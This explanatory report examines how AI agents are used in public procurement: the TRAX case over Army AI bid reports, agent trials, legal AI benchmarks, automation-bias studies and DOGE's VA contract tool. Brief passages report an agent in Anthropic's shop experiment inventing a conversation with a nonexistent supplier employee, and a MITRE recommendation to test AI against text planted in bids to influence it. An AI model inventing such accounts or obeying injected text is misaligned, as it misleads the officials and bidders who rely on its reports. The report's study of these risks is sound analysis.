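The objection is strongest for omissions. A board member can read the agent's summary slowly, question every line and still not learn about the weekend cover. Having the authority to overrule the agent doesn't help if the member doesn't know there is anything to overrule. The wording of the flagged gap can also matter a lot. The board knows to check the annexes if the agent writes "No weekend response time found in the main text; annexes not searched", but has a reason to stop looking if it writes "Keller offers no weekend cover".

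If a person has to open every bid, the buyer loses some of the time the agent saved. The ICO's recruitment report acknowledges that employers use these tools to reduce human labour, yet it expects meaningful human involvement for every applicant if the employer wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions. The extra reading might take a day for eight bids, but a buyer with 400 might have to either publish a simple qualifying rule for the first cut or admit that the software is rejecting bidders and check whether the law allows that.

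## How has a court examined AI reports produced during a bid evaluation?

In 2026 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims considered AI reports on three bids in *TRAX International Corp. v. United States*, a case about an Army contract worth about $450 million. The court added the reports to the administrative record over the government's objection, but ruled against TRAX, the losing bidder that had complained about them. It released the public version of its opinion on 22 September.

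### The competition at White Sands

In May 2025 the Army invited bids for engineering support to the test centre at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Defense Department's largest open-air land test range. The contract could last five and a half years if the Army used every option. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the decision on TRAX's first protest, sets out the evaluation criteria. Mission capability mattered most, followed by past performance and small-business participation, and these three together counted for significantly more than cost.

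Three companies bid. TRAX's main rival was Southwest Range Services, a joint venture that was already doing the work. The two companies received the same overall rating on every non-cost factor, so the source selection authority compared the board's detailed findings on the two parts of mission capability.

| | Southwest Range | TRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths |
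| Continuity of operations | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness |
| Evaluated cost | $449,372,096 | $419,992,258 |

The source selection authority concluded that Southwest Range's bid was technically better and worth the extra $29.4 million.

### One mistaken weakness

The only weakness the board assigned to TRAX's bid was a mistake. The board had criticised TRAX for planning to reassign the existing staff by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX replied that its bid mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that nothing in the section on reassigning staff described such a plan. The Army conceded the error but argued that it had made no difference to the award.

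GAO agreed and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. A protester must show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the agency's error. The source selection authority had listed the weakness when comparing the bids, but the explanation of why Southwest Range's bid was better relied on that bid's strengths and did not mention the weakness. The weakness also fell under continuity of operations, the much less important of the two parts.

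One objection to this reasoning is that GAO did not discuss whether TRAX would have been rated "outstanding" on continuity of operations without the weakness. That was the only part on which the two companies' ratings differed. But a higher rating might not have helped TRAX much, because Southwest Range would still have had three significant strengths on that part to TRAX's two ordinary ones, and it was also ahead on management and staffing.

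GAO checked other findings against the bids. The board had praised Southwest Range for planning to keep all the existing staff, but TRAX pointed to a passage in the company's bid that gave a figure of 97 per cent. GAO read the passage in context and found that the figure described the start of the previous contract, in December 2019. The same check works just as well on a finding written by software.

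GAO's test for harmless errors is harder to apply to an omission. If an award decision doesn't mention a mistaken weakness, that suggests the weakness didn't matter. But if the hospital's agent misses Anna Keller's weekend cover, the decision will probably not mention it because the official never heard of it. Keller would then have to argue about what the official would have done with the information.

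GAO's decision did not discuss AI, but TRAX made AI a central part of its case in the Court of Federal Claims. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) dates the complaint to late July. In it, TRAX called the mistaken weakness "a classic AI hallucination" with invented references to its bid, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026). A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. TRAX said nobody on the board had checked the weakness before the board sent its report to the source selection authority. The Army said the source selection authority had not used AI to evaluate bids, but according to TRAX, the Army "refused to say" whether the board had.

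### The trial of FAST TRACK

The evaluation had involved AI, though the government's first account made its role sound very small. A National Law Review article on the ruling gives the fullest description. The Army had told an analyst to test whether an AI platform called FAST TRACK could help with future source selections. The analyst used it to write evaluations of the three live bids.

The government first told the court that the evaluation board had looked at only one of these reports and had found it "not useable" and not a "reliable tool". It also said that the reports had never entered the contract file and that nobody had used them in the decision. Supplemental declarations (formal written statements to the court) then revealed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

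| Bid | Who received the AI report | Overlap with the board's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TRAX | Contracting officer and two board members | Minimal |
| Southwest Range | Contracting officer and two board members | Minimal |
| Third bidder | The whole board, at a meeting | Several passages nearly identical, sentence for sentence |

The Army could have avoided most of this trouble by testing the tool on bids from a finished competition. The analyst could then have compared FAST TRACK's findings with a completed human evaluation, and the officials choosing a contractor for White Sands would have had no AI reports on the bids.

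The inaccurate first account led the court to issue a separate order on 5 October seeking more information about the government's declarations, according to a shorter National Law Review note on the case. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026), in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions*, reported that a judge of the court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions. The judge was concerned about factual misrepresentations of the Army's use of AI to evaluate bids, a description that closely fits TRAX. The order is not a finding of misconduct, and the declarations may have been wrong because somebody forgot an email.

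The court has taken similar steps over records that did not involve AI. PubK reported that, in a case Oak Grove Technologies brought about an Army training contract, the court ordered the government to show why it should not be sanctioned for leaving documents out of the record. One missing document showed that a bidder ranked ahead of Oak Grove was ineligible. Another, a letter removing the chair of the evaluation board, indicated that the chair had not judged the bids fairly.

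### Considering a report and relying on it

The government mainly argued that the FAST TRACK reports could be left out of the record because the Army had not relied on them. The court treated this as the wrong test. The record has to contain what the officials considered, whether or not it affected their decision. Otherwise an agency could file only the documents that support the award, and a court could not check the agency's claim that it had ignored the others.

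According to the longer National Law Review article, the court gave three reasons for adding the reports. One was that they were relevant. Unlike a general demonstration of the software, they assessed the merits of the competing bids, so they bore directly on TRAX's claim that AI had introduced errors.

The court also found that the analyst had probably produced the reports during the decision-making process. The government said they were produced after the board had finalised its evaluations. The court doubted this because the AI report and the board's text used similar wording for one bidder, which suggested that the report might have informed the board's text.

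Finally, the court found that officials had considered the reports. The whole board had met to review one of them, and the court held that the board's low opinion of it "has no bearing on whether it was considered". For the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range, the court found it enough that the contracting officer and two board members had received them.

The test for consideration is therefore fairly easy to meet. If sending officials a report on a live bid is enough, they cannot keep it out of the record by leaving the attachment unopened. It is less clear whether the record includes a report that never leaves the analyst's computer, or an AI agent's working notes when officials receive only the finished summary. The ruling does not entitle bidders to every AI-related document or require agencies to keep every AI analysis from a procurement.

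Once the AI reports were in the record, the court could not simply accept the government's description of them. The board had supposedly found the third bidder's report unusable, yet its own evaluation of that bidder contained almost the same sentences. This overlap weakens a possible agency objection that the reports came from a failed experiment and should not count as evidence, since evaluators read many things they then dismiss.

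Copying from FAST TRACK is the obvious explanation for the shared sentences, but the board and the tool might both have borrowed phrases from the bid, or the analyst might have given the tool a draft of the board's evaluation. Nobody could have investigated these possibilities without the reports.

### Why TRAX still lost

The strongest evidence of copying concerned the evaluation of a third bidder, which had not brought the case. Even if the tool had written that whole evaluation, it would not have made TRAX's bid look worse or Southwest Range's look better. The evaluations of those two bids had minimal overlap with the tool's output, and TRAX identified no error that it could trace to AI in the findings it challenged.

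The weakness was an error, but a human evaluator who confused two sections of a long document could have made the same one. TRAX complained that the Army had never explained how the error happened. The missing explanation was suspicious, but it did not connect the weakness to FAST TRACK.

TRAX also argued that, even without a particular error, the court should give the findings less deference because AI might have produced them. Courts normally defer to an agency's judgment of technical merit because the agency's officials have exercised it, and the complaint said that the court's deference extends to "agency judgments and discretion, not algorithms". The court rejected the argument because TRAX had not shown why any reliance on AI would by itself undermine the findings. According to the shorter National Law Review note, the court acknowledged the near-identical passages but held that "more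 is needed" to establish improper reliance.

The court left it to TRAX to show that AI had damaged the evaluation, which was less favourable to bidders than some lawyers had expected. Ira Rushing of the law firm Tully Rinckey had told Federal News Network that agencies now had to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. He thought a poorly documented review would automatically look arbitrary.

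The hospital example suggests what a stronger case would look like. Suppose the agent's report says that Keller offers no weekend cover, and the same sentence appears in the board's evaluation. Keller's annex proves it false, but the award decision cites the lack of weekend cover as a reason for choosing Harlow Medical. Keller could then trace the error from the tool to the board to the award. TRAX could point to an admitted error but could not show where it came from, and GAO had already found that the award did not depend on it.

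Keller might not need the first link, because a false finding that decided an award is a good ground of protest even if a person rather than an AI invented it. AI reports help mainly by showing how an error arose, or by revealing errors that are not obvious from the official evaluation.

The Court of Federal Claims is a trial court, so its other judges may follow the TRAX ruling but do not have to. The shorter National Law Review note incorrectly calls it an appellate court. TRAX could appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, whose decisions bind the Court of Federal Claims. The coverage up to 8 October does not mention an appeal.

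### Showing that the judgment was the official's own

Section 15.308 of the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the source selection authority to exercise independent judgment and to compare the bids against all the criteria in the solicitation. At White Sands, the award document identified specific strengths in Southwest Range's bid and explained why they justified a higher price. A statement that the official merely agreed with the board would have been much weaker evidence of independent judgment.

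Section 15.308 applies to the person who chooses the winner, though, and that person may use the board's findings. TRAX alleged that the source selection authority had "simply adopted" those findings. If FAST TRACK had written them, the authority could have compared them carefully and still based the award on judgments that no person had made. The shorter National Law Review note says that evaluators cannot simply adopt AI output either. That is a sensible reading of procurement law as a whole, but it goes further than section 15.308. Federal News Network points out that no federal acquisition rule specifically addresses AI in bid evaluation.

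A bidder that wants to challenge the board's part of the work can rely on the requirement that agencies explain their own decisions, as in the case about the tax agency's scanning contract. This requirement comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US statute on how agencies act and how courts review them. The same court applied it again on 9 January 2026 in *Eleit Technology, Inc. v. United States*. Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, reports that the court blocked an order placed by the Army's Aviation and Missile Command because the technical evaluation did not contain enough explanation for a court to review. Setty (2026), in *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract*, apparently describing the same case, says that the order was for managing technical publications. The judge found a "substantial chance"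 that the protester would have won under a proper evaluation.

Eleit won because the Army had failed to explain the evaluators' conclusions, so Eleit did not have to find out how they had reached them. A bidder that suspects the evaluators used AI could make the same argument. If the board gives Keller a significant weakness and the file does not explain why, she can object to the missing explanation without proving that software wrote the weakness.

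But this argument may become less useful as agencies adopt language models, because the models are good at writing explanations. An agent could give every rating a paragraph of plausible reasons with page references, and the file might look better than one written by a tired board. The file would satisfy a court that wanted an explanation, even if no official had considered the reasons before signing.

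Notes of what the officials did with the agent's text are better evidence, even when the officials agreed with it. The board can record which pages of the bid it read and why the point matters for this contract. At White Sands, a dated note from the board's meeting about the third bidder's report, listing the report's faults, would have supported the claim that the report was unusable. The note might also have helped someone notice that the evaluation contained the same sentences as the report.

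### What bidders can find out

A bidder can ask for an AI report only if it suspects that one exists, and until now most have had little evidence of one. In an earlier protest by Salient CRGT, an information technology contractor, GAO treated the allegation about AI as abandoned and so did not rule on it. A lawyer in Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) expects more protests of this kind, but expects them to be hard to prove if agencies do not report the use as "high-impact", the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for a consequential decision.

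Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, told Federal News Network that agencies should state in the solicitation whether they will use AI, and where. He distinguished between using AI to check that bids are complete and using it to evaluate them. Early disclosure might affect how companies write their bids, though he thought the effect would probably be small. He expected agencies to tell bidders "a little bit, but not a lot".

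The next opportunity is the debriefing, at which the agency explains the result to a losing bidder. The longer National Law Review article suggests asking whether anyone generated AI reports on particular bids, when, and who received them. These questions closely follow the court's reasons. They are also more useful than asking whether the agency "used AI", because the Army could have answered no on the grounds that it had only run a test.

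None of this helps much if the agency does not know that an evaluator used AI. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns about evaluators who use AI tools without their agency's approval, for example to summarise bids or draft findings. The article is a lawyer's warning and does not show how common the practice is. The FAST TRACK trial was at least an assigned task, and its reports went to several people who could later be asked about them. If a board member had instead pasted Keller's bid into a public chatbot, read the answer and closed the window, the answer would have been part of what that member considered, but there might be no copy for a court to add to the record.

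## How accurately do AI agents assemble facts, chronologies and drafts?

In February 2026 ATARC, which brings together technologists from US government, industry and universities, reported on a trial of three AI agents. They reviewed an invented company's $8.5 million proposal for an invented agency's data project. One agent checked it against the Federal Acquisition Regulation, another against presidential executive orders, and the third against technical requirements such as cybersecurity. The agents mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025.

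The system produced two analyses, and both identified the lack of a Certificate of Current Cost or Pricing Data as a critical gap in the proposal. In this certificate, a supplier confirms that its cost figures are accurate, complete and up to date. ATARC says the system was right to call the gap an "immediate rejection risk", because nobody can waive the certificate. Under the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation, however, the supplier certifies its figures as of the date when the two sides agree a price, so a first proposal may properly come without the certificate. Officials must not demand certified figures if there is adequate price competition, and the head of the contracting activity can waive the requirement in exceptional cases. The trial's main finding may therefore have been wrong, depending on how the mock purchase was supposed to work.

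ATARC did not measure accuracy. It reports no answer key, no human review of the same proposal, and no count of missed or false findings. It treats the match between the two analyses as confirmation, but the same system produced both and could easily have made the same mistake twice. Its list of limitations includes false alarms, missed problems, and exceptions or waivers that depend on the circumstances. The output also did not show when the stored rules were last updated, which is a serious gap while officials are rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

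Two co-chairs of the ATARC group claimed much more in Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement*, writing, "We have the proof." One of them leads data and AI sales to the public sector at Amazon Web Services, whose cloud hosted the trial. Their article lists details of the security framework among the gaps the agents found, while ATARC's report lists security among the proposal's strengths. The two descriptions may be compatible, but nobody can check without an answer key.

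The co-chairs also say that the human reviewer made every final determination. Yet ATARC describes one agent's output as "compliance determinations with supporting evidence". Only an authorised official can make a determination, so the agents had produced inferences and recommendations. If a contract specialist pastes one of these into the file and calls it a determination, as ATARC does, it will look as if an official has already decided.

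### Checking a file against the rules

In *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages*, Navy officials Nangia and Wardwell (2025) compared an AI tool with human reviewers in a small test. They used NIPR GPT, a Defense Department platform for language models, to review three justifications for limiting competition, the kind of document the hospital needs for its emergency scanner contract. The tool also made four of the formal reviewers' five comments on one file and six of seven on another. The paper gives no figure for the third.

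Twelve comments are too few for a reliable error rate. The paper treats the rise from 80 to 86 per cent as a sign that the tool was learning, but a single comment accounts for 20 percentage points on the first file and 14 on the second. The score also excludes any wrong comments the tool added, so a tool that objected to every paragraph could get a perfect score. The team had also loaded documents with Navy reviewers' annotations into the tool's reference library, which may have made the tool more likely to agree with the reviewers.

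The team also asked the tool to find missing clauses in contracts, using structured data about each award. The data did not include attachments, so a clause reported as missing could still be in the full contract, and specialists had to check. The output also contained wrong references and missed some language.

ATARC wants future agents to attach a confidence score to each finding, and Nangia and Wardwell tried something similar. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model from early 2025, graded an acquisition plan from A to F on each requirement. The team's software calculated a confidence score for each grade from the probabilities the model had assigned to the possible grades. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong grade, so the score is useful only if somebody has checked the model's grades against correct ones and found that grades with higher scores are more often right.

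*Accelerating the Future* (Novak, Bouffard and Miles, 2025), a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE and a defence industry association, estimates how much human oversight various tasks need. It rates the need as "Low" both for matching clauses to a contract and for drafting a determination and findings. These estimates are not based on measurements, and the paper says they need validation. The Navy's trouble with clauses is a reason to doubt the rating for clause matching. The rating for drafting is also doubtful, because the findings must support every element of a legal test.

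Five of the same people worked on *Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe and Turnipseed, 2026), a MITRE paper from a year later. It reports no accuracy measurements either, but it would require a person to approve any AI output used in a justification for a direct award. It also recommends testing AI systems for resistance to manipulation, since bidders' documents may contain text meant to influence an AI.

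### Recommending a strategy

In *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Last (2026) gave eight AI models the planning scenario for the Joint Common Missile, a US weapon programme cancelled in 2004, and asked them to recommend a strategy. Over 240 runs, the models chose to develop the missile in a single step 96 per cent of the time, which was the cancelled programme's strategy. Of 31 acquisition professionals who had faced the same scenario, 77 per cent chose to develop it in stages, as the successful successor programme did.

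This is one case, and the cancellation does not prove that the single-step strategy was a mistake. The professionals also answered long after 2004, so some may have known how the programme ended. The models' lack of variety is more useful evidence. They nearly always gave the same answer, while the professionals spread their choices almost evenly over the available strategies. An official would therefore have learned very little from finding that several models agreed, and ATARC's two matching analyses call for the same caution.

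### Extracting facts and building chronologies

The fullest comparison of AI with people on preparatory work is the *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, obtained documents, questions and ideal answers from US law firms. Independent lawyers answered the questions without generative AI, believing the work came from an ordinary client. Vals compared their answers with those of commercial legal AI products. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of expected points included in the answer.

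| Task | Lawyers | AI products | Number of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from documents | 71.1 | 64.0 to 75.1 | 4 |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1 | 72.7 to 94.8 | 4 |
| Summarising a document | 50.3 | 58.9 to 77.2 | 4 |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | 64.8 to 77.8 | 2 |
| Building a chronology | 80.2 | 66.9 to 80.2 | 3 |
| Amending contracts and reviewing changes | 79.7 | 53.6 to 65.0 | 2 |
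| Researching company filings | 70.1 | 55.2 | 1 |

The chronology test had ten questions, each about a single document, and 118 expected dates and facts. The best product, Harvey's assistant, tied with the lawyers at 80.2 per cent, so both left out about a fifth of what the law firms expected. The three longest documents had three of the four lowest average scores. But even on a five-page labour ruling, the average was 78.2 per cent, and only Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel found all the expected events.

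The hospital's chronology would be harder, because its facts are spread over letters, contracts and service logs. Vals notes that its task was much simpler than a real dispute. A language model scored the answers by checking whether each expected fact was present, so an invented event would not have lowered the score. Vendors could also withdraw a product from any task before publication, as vLex did from chronologies, so the published results may be better than those of the market as a whole.

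The products reliably copied out a single named clause but did worse when the answer was in several places. When asked for all the text disclaiming warranties in a contract, no product found all three of the separate clauses that did so.

The lawyers were clearly better at amending contracts and reviewing changes. In one example, the only change to a licence agreement was a new clause on page 11, which the lawyers found and explained. One product asked for the original agreement, while the other reported the new clause along with many changes that nobody had made. Vals gives Harvey's overall score on this task as 65.0 per cent in its results table and 59.4 per cent in the text, but the lawyers scored well above both. A hospital would have had good reason to hesitate before using an agent to compare two versions of the scanner contract.

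The test used a version of CoCounsel from August 2024, and current models may do much better. Vals did not repeat the chronology test in its later edition.

### Finding the law

The October 2025 edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR* covers only legal research. In July 2025, Vals put 200 questions about US law to three specialist products and to ChatGPT, and compared their answers with those of lawyers at a US firm. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 per cent, and presentation for 10 per cent.

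The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers scored 69. On accuracy alone, the products scored between 78 and 81 per cent. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and they may have lost marks because their shorter answers left out points that the law firms expected. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. A US purchase can raise a similar difficulty, because a statute, the interim federal rules and an agency's own rules may all apply to it.

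According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published, so the scores cover only products whose makers agreed to publication. Vals also asked each question without follow-up, while a contract specialist could ask an agent to look again.

Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, released a harder test in March 2026. Anderson (2026), in *Harvey AI Launches BigLaw Bench Research to Test Legal AI Limits*, reports that it contains case-law problems that leading models cannot solve reliably even with web search. Harvey chose the problems because models struggle with them, so a low score would not show how often models fail on ordinary questions. The test does show that web access had not made models reliable at finding the right case.

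### Drafting from long documents in 2026

The newest tests measure how well agents produce finished work. In May 2026 Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark, which it describes as more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, with over 75,000 marking criteria written by experts. In the version Vals AI runs, the agent can search, read and edit files, run commands, and work with Word documents and spreadsheets. This work is much closer to assembling the hospital's file than answering one question about one document is.

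*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) scored leading models by an "all-pass" standard, which counts a task as complete only if the output meets every criterion. The models completed less than 10 per cent of the tasks, according to *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026), a short item on a blockchain news site.

A model can fail most tasks under the all-pass standard with drafts that are mostly right, because a task has about 60 criteria on average. If a draft had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, and errors were independent, it would meet all 60 only about 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per criterion, it would do so about 55 per cent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so this calculation is only an illustration. Jewell, the Army contracting official, hoped for drafts that were 70 to 90 per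 cent finished. All of these would fail the all-pass standard, but many would still save a contract specialist days of work. The standard is more useful for estimating how often an official could sign a draft without correcting anything.

Others have begun to run the benchmark independently. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced a version with 120 private tasks, also scored by all-pass rate. Vals uses a separate hidden set and warns that its results are not comparable with that version. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) raises the concern that a company in the market built the benchmark. Private tasks do not remove this concern, because Harvey still decided what good legal work looks like and sells a product that does it.

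The tasks range from mergers to tax and bankruptcy, so they are only a rough guide to procurement files. The first results date from May 2026, and models released since then may do considerably better. The newer tasks are longer and marked far more strictly than those of early 2025, when the best product matched lawyers on chronologies, so the low all-pass figure does not mean that AI has become worse since then.

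### Four kinds of error in a legal file

A single accuracy percentage combines errors with very different consequences. For a legal file, it helps to separate invented content, omissions, true facts attributed to the wrong source, and summaries that drop a qualification.

On 28 January 2026, GAO addressed what looked like invented legal citations in a protest by Bramstedt Surgical, which maintains surgical instruments for the Department of Veterans Affairs. Bramstedt argued that the department should have told it directly about a competition, but the department had properly advertised it online, and GAO dismissed the protest for lacking a sufficient legal basis. *Beware the “Hallmarks” of AI*, an account by the law firm PilieroMazza, reports that GAO then devoted three pages to citations to authorities that did not exist, which GAO said "bear the hallmarks" of AI. GAO did not determine whether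 the company or its lawyer had used AI, but it warned that future filings with invented authorities could lead to sanctions.

In a protest, the other side's lawyers have a strong incentive to check each citation, but there may be no opposing lawyer to read the hospital's justification for a direct award until after the contracting officer has signed it. If the officer's view of what counts as "compelling" urgency rests on a ruling that doesn't exist, that part of the reasoning has no legal support. A quick search will usually show whether a cited ruling exists, but an invented fact without a citation can take much longer to check. In Anthropic's shop experiment, the agent described a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist. Disproving a similar claim in a market survey might take several telephone calls.

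Omissions were common in the Vals tests, such as the missing disclaimers and chronology entries. If the hospital's agent leaves the scanner company's loss-making accounts out of the chronology, the emergency will look unforeseeable, and checking every entry against its source would not reveal the omission. Someone would have to search the hospital's files for anything the chronology left out, and a competitor with a copy of the accounts might notice the gap first.

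An agent can also report a true fact but cite the wrong document for it. Suppose one maintenance company writes that it can start within a week and another that it needs a month, and the agent cites the second letter for the one-week offer. A technical employee who checks the letter may delete the one-week offer, which the hospital needs to know about, while one who doesn't check it certifies a statement that the cited source contradicts. Legal citations can have the same problem. PilieroMazza says GAO has also seen filings that cite real cases for points the cases do not support. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases because someone has to read the case as well as confirm that it exists.

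A correct answer can also rest on weak sources. In the 2025 Vals study, ChatGPT and the lawyers both answered a question about the law in all 50 states correctly and completely, but mainly cited a handful of public sources that the markers did not consider authoritative. A contracting officer who has to defend a finding in court needs to cite the law itself.

The last kind of error is an otherwise accurate summary that omits a qualification. One Vals question asked how many lawyers had represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she gave evidence in 2017. Page 2 of the transcript lists three. On page 14, two of the company's lawyers say that they also represent her as chief executive, so the expected answer was five. vLex's Vincent AI was the only AI product that took the later passage into account, and the human lawyers missed it.

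Legal tests often depend on such qualifications. The hospital's agent made this kind of error when it wrote that a maintenance company could not service the hospital's scanners, when the company had refused only to service one old model. The company's email did contain a refusal, so a quick look might have seemed to confirm the agent's sentence. Even a careful comparison with the cited email would miss the error if the qualification had come in a later message, as it did in the Holmes transcript, 12 pages later.

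## Does the official's review catch the agent's errors?

Procurement law leaves decisions to the official who signs, so catching errors in an AI agent's facts or drafts depends on that official. Officials may accept bad advice from software without checking it enough (automation bias), but they may also reject good advice. Researchers have looked for both problems among civil servants, teachers, doctors, police officers and law students. None of the experiments below involved contracting officers, so the results apply to purchasing only by analogy.

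### Do people defer to software?

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to assess teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, even in the third experiment, where the participants were 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no general automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination.

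These results show whether officials trust software more than a colleague. People can trust both too much, so the comparison doesn't show how many wrong predictions officials would catch.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, made a similar comparison and did find a difference. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work, a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The score was deliberately wrong, since the work had either four right answers and deserved 8, or one and deserved 2.

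The teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the correct one when the harsh score supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away when it supposedly came from an AI system. That is an increase of about 14 per cent in the raw averages and 22 per cent in the researchers' regression. For lenient scores, the label made no statistically significant difference. A teacher who left the harsh score unchanged would have been 3 points off, so nearly half the error remained even when the score supposedly came from a colleague. The teachers could have found the error by counting the right answers.

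The experiment used a single exercise with nothing at stake, and the researchers donated 50 cents to charity for each response. One of them, Rigissa Megalokonomou, told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers had rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Telling an evaluation board to be sceptical of the weaknesses an agent drafts may therefore not be enough.

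Expertise and a stake in the result seem to help reviewers catch an AI's errors. The 2025 *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found a similar pattern. On easy identification tasks where the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

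An experienced contracting officer may therefore do better than most experimental subjects, but perhaps not when short of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Correcting a sentence in a procurement file may mean searching through a year of emails.

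### Checking court files with an AI assistant

The closest experiment to reviewing a procurement file comes from debt cases. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, an American court can give the creditor a default judgment if the papers meet certain legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles. It uses a language model to recommend a finding on each requirement and quote the passages that support it. Other software then checks that each quotation appears in the file.

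The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases of about 55 pages on average, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88 per cent for the others, and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. The next table gives the percentage of real defects that each group found.

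| Requirement | Defective cases | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and within the time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address proven | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance of the debt proven | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Ownership of the debt proven | 6 | 50% | 50% |

There were few defects, and most of the changes amount to one or two cases. Students using the assistant wrongly rejected fewer valid cases, which accounts for much of the improvement in accuracy. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but for various requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations where unaided students had judged correctly.

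This is encouraging for a narrow kind of review. The students had a fixed list of questions and could quickly compare each answer with a quotation. Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants help most when an answer is faster to check than to find, such as a contract's end date.

Review without AI was also poor. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. Court staff spend about four minutes on a case.

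### Good advice that reviewers reject

A reviewer who ignores an agent's correct warning can do as much damage as one who accepts its mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions about their cases. The predictions did not improve performance on average, though information about the patient's circumstances did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

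A contracting officer could also mistake two related sources for independent ones. Suppose the agent's summary and a specialist's memo both say that a maintenance company cannot service the hospital's scanners. If both rely on the same email, the officer has only one piece of evidence.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people doing online fact-checking also gave AI predictions too little weight, and made less effort when the AI was confident. The same reviewers could therefore ignore useful advice and still be less careful because of it. *‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers tended to follow advice from a mock predictive policing system when it matched their professional intuition. A procurement officer who already favours the current supplier might likewise accept an agent's warning about a rival and dismiss one about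 that supplier.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each radiology case to either a person or an AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. Procurement could divide mechanical checks this way, such as looking up a supplier's registration, but not determinations, which the law reserves for an official however well the software performs.

### The AI tool that flagged veterans' contracts

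In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, was reviewing its contracts under an executive order that gave agencies 30 days to finish. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then under Elon Musk, used an AI tool to suggest which VA contracts to cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the tool's code. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, had finished the first version on his second day in the job, using AI to write some of the code.

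The tool gave an older OpenAI model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, which contained little more than summary information. Lavingia told the model to mark contracts "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation, unless they directly supported patient care. He did not tell it how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases contained the correct values. The model also marked internet service, which every hospital needs, and a core part of the VA's own purchasing system as munchable.

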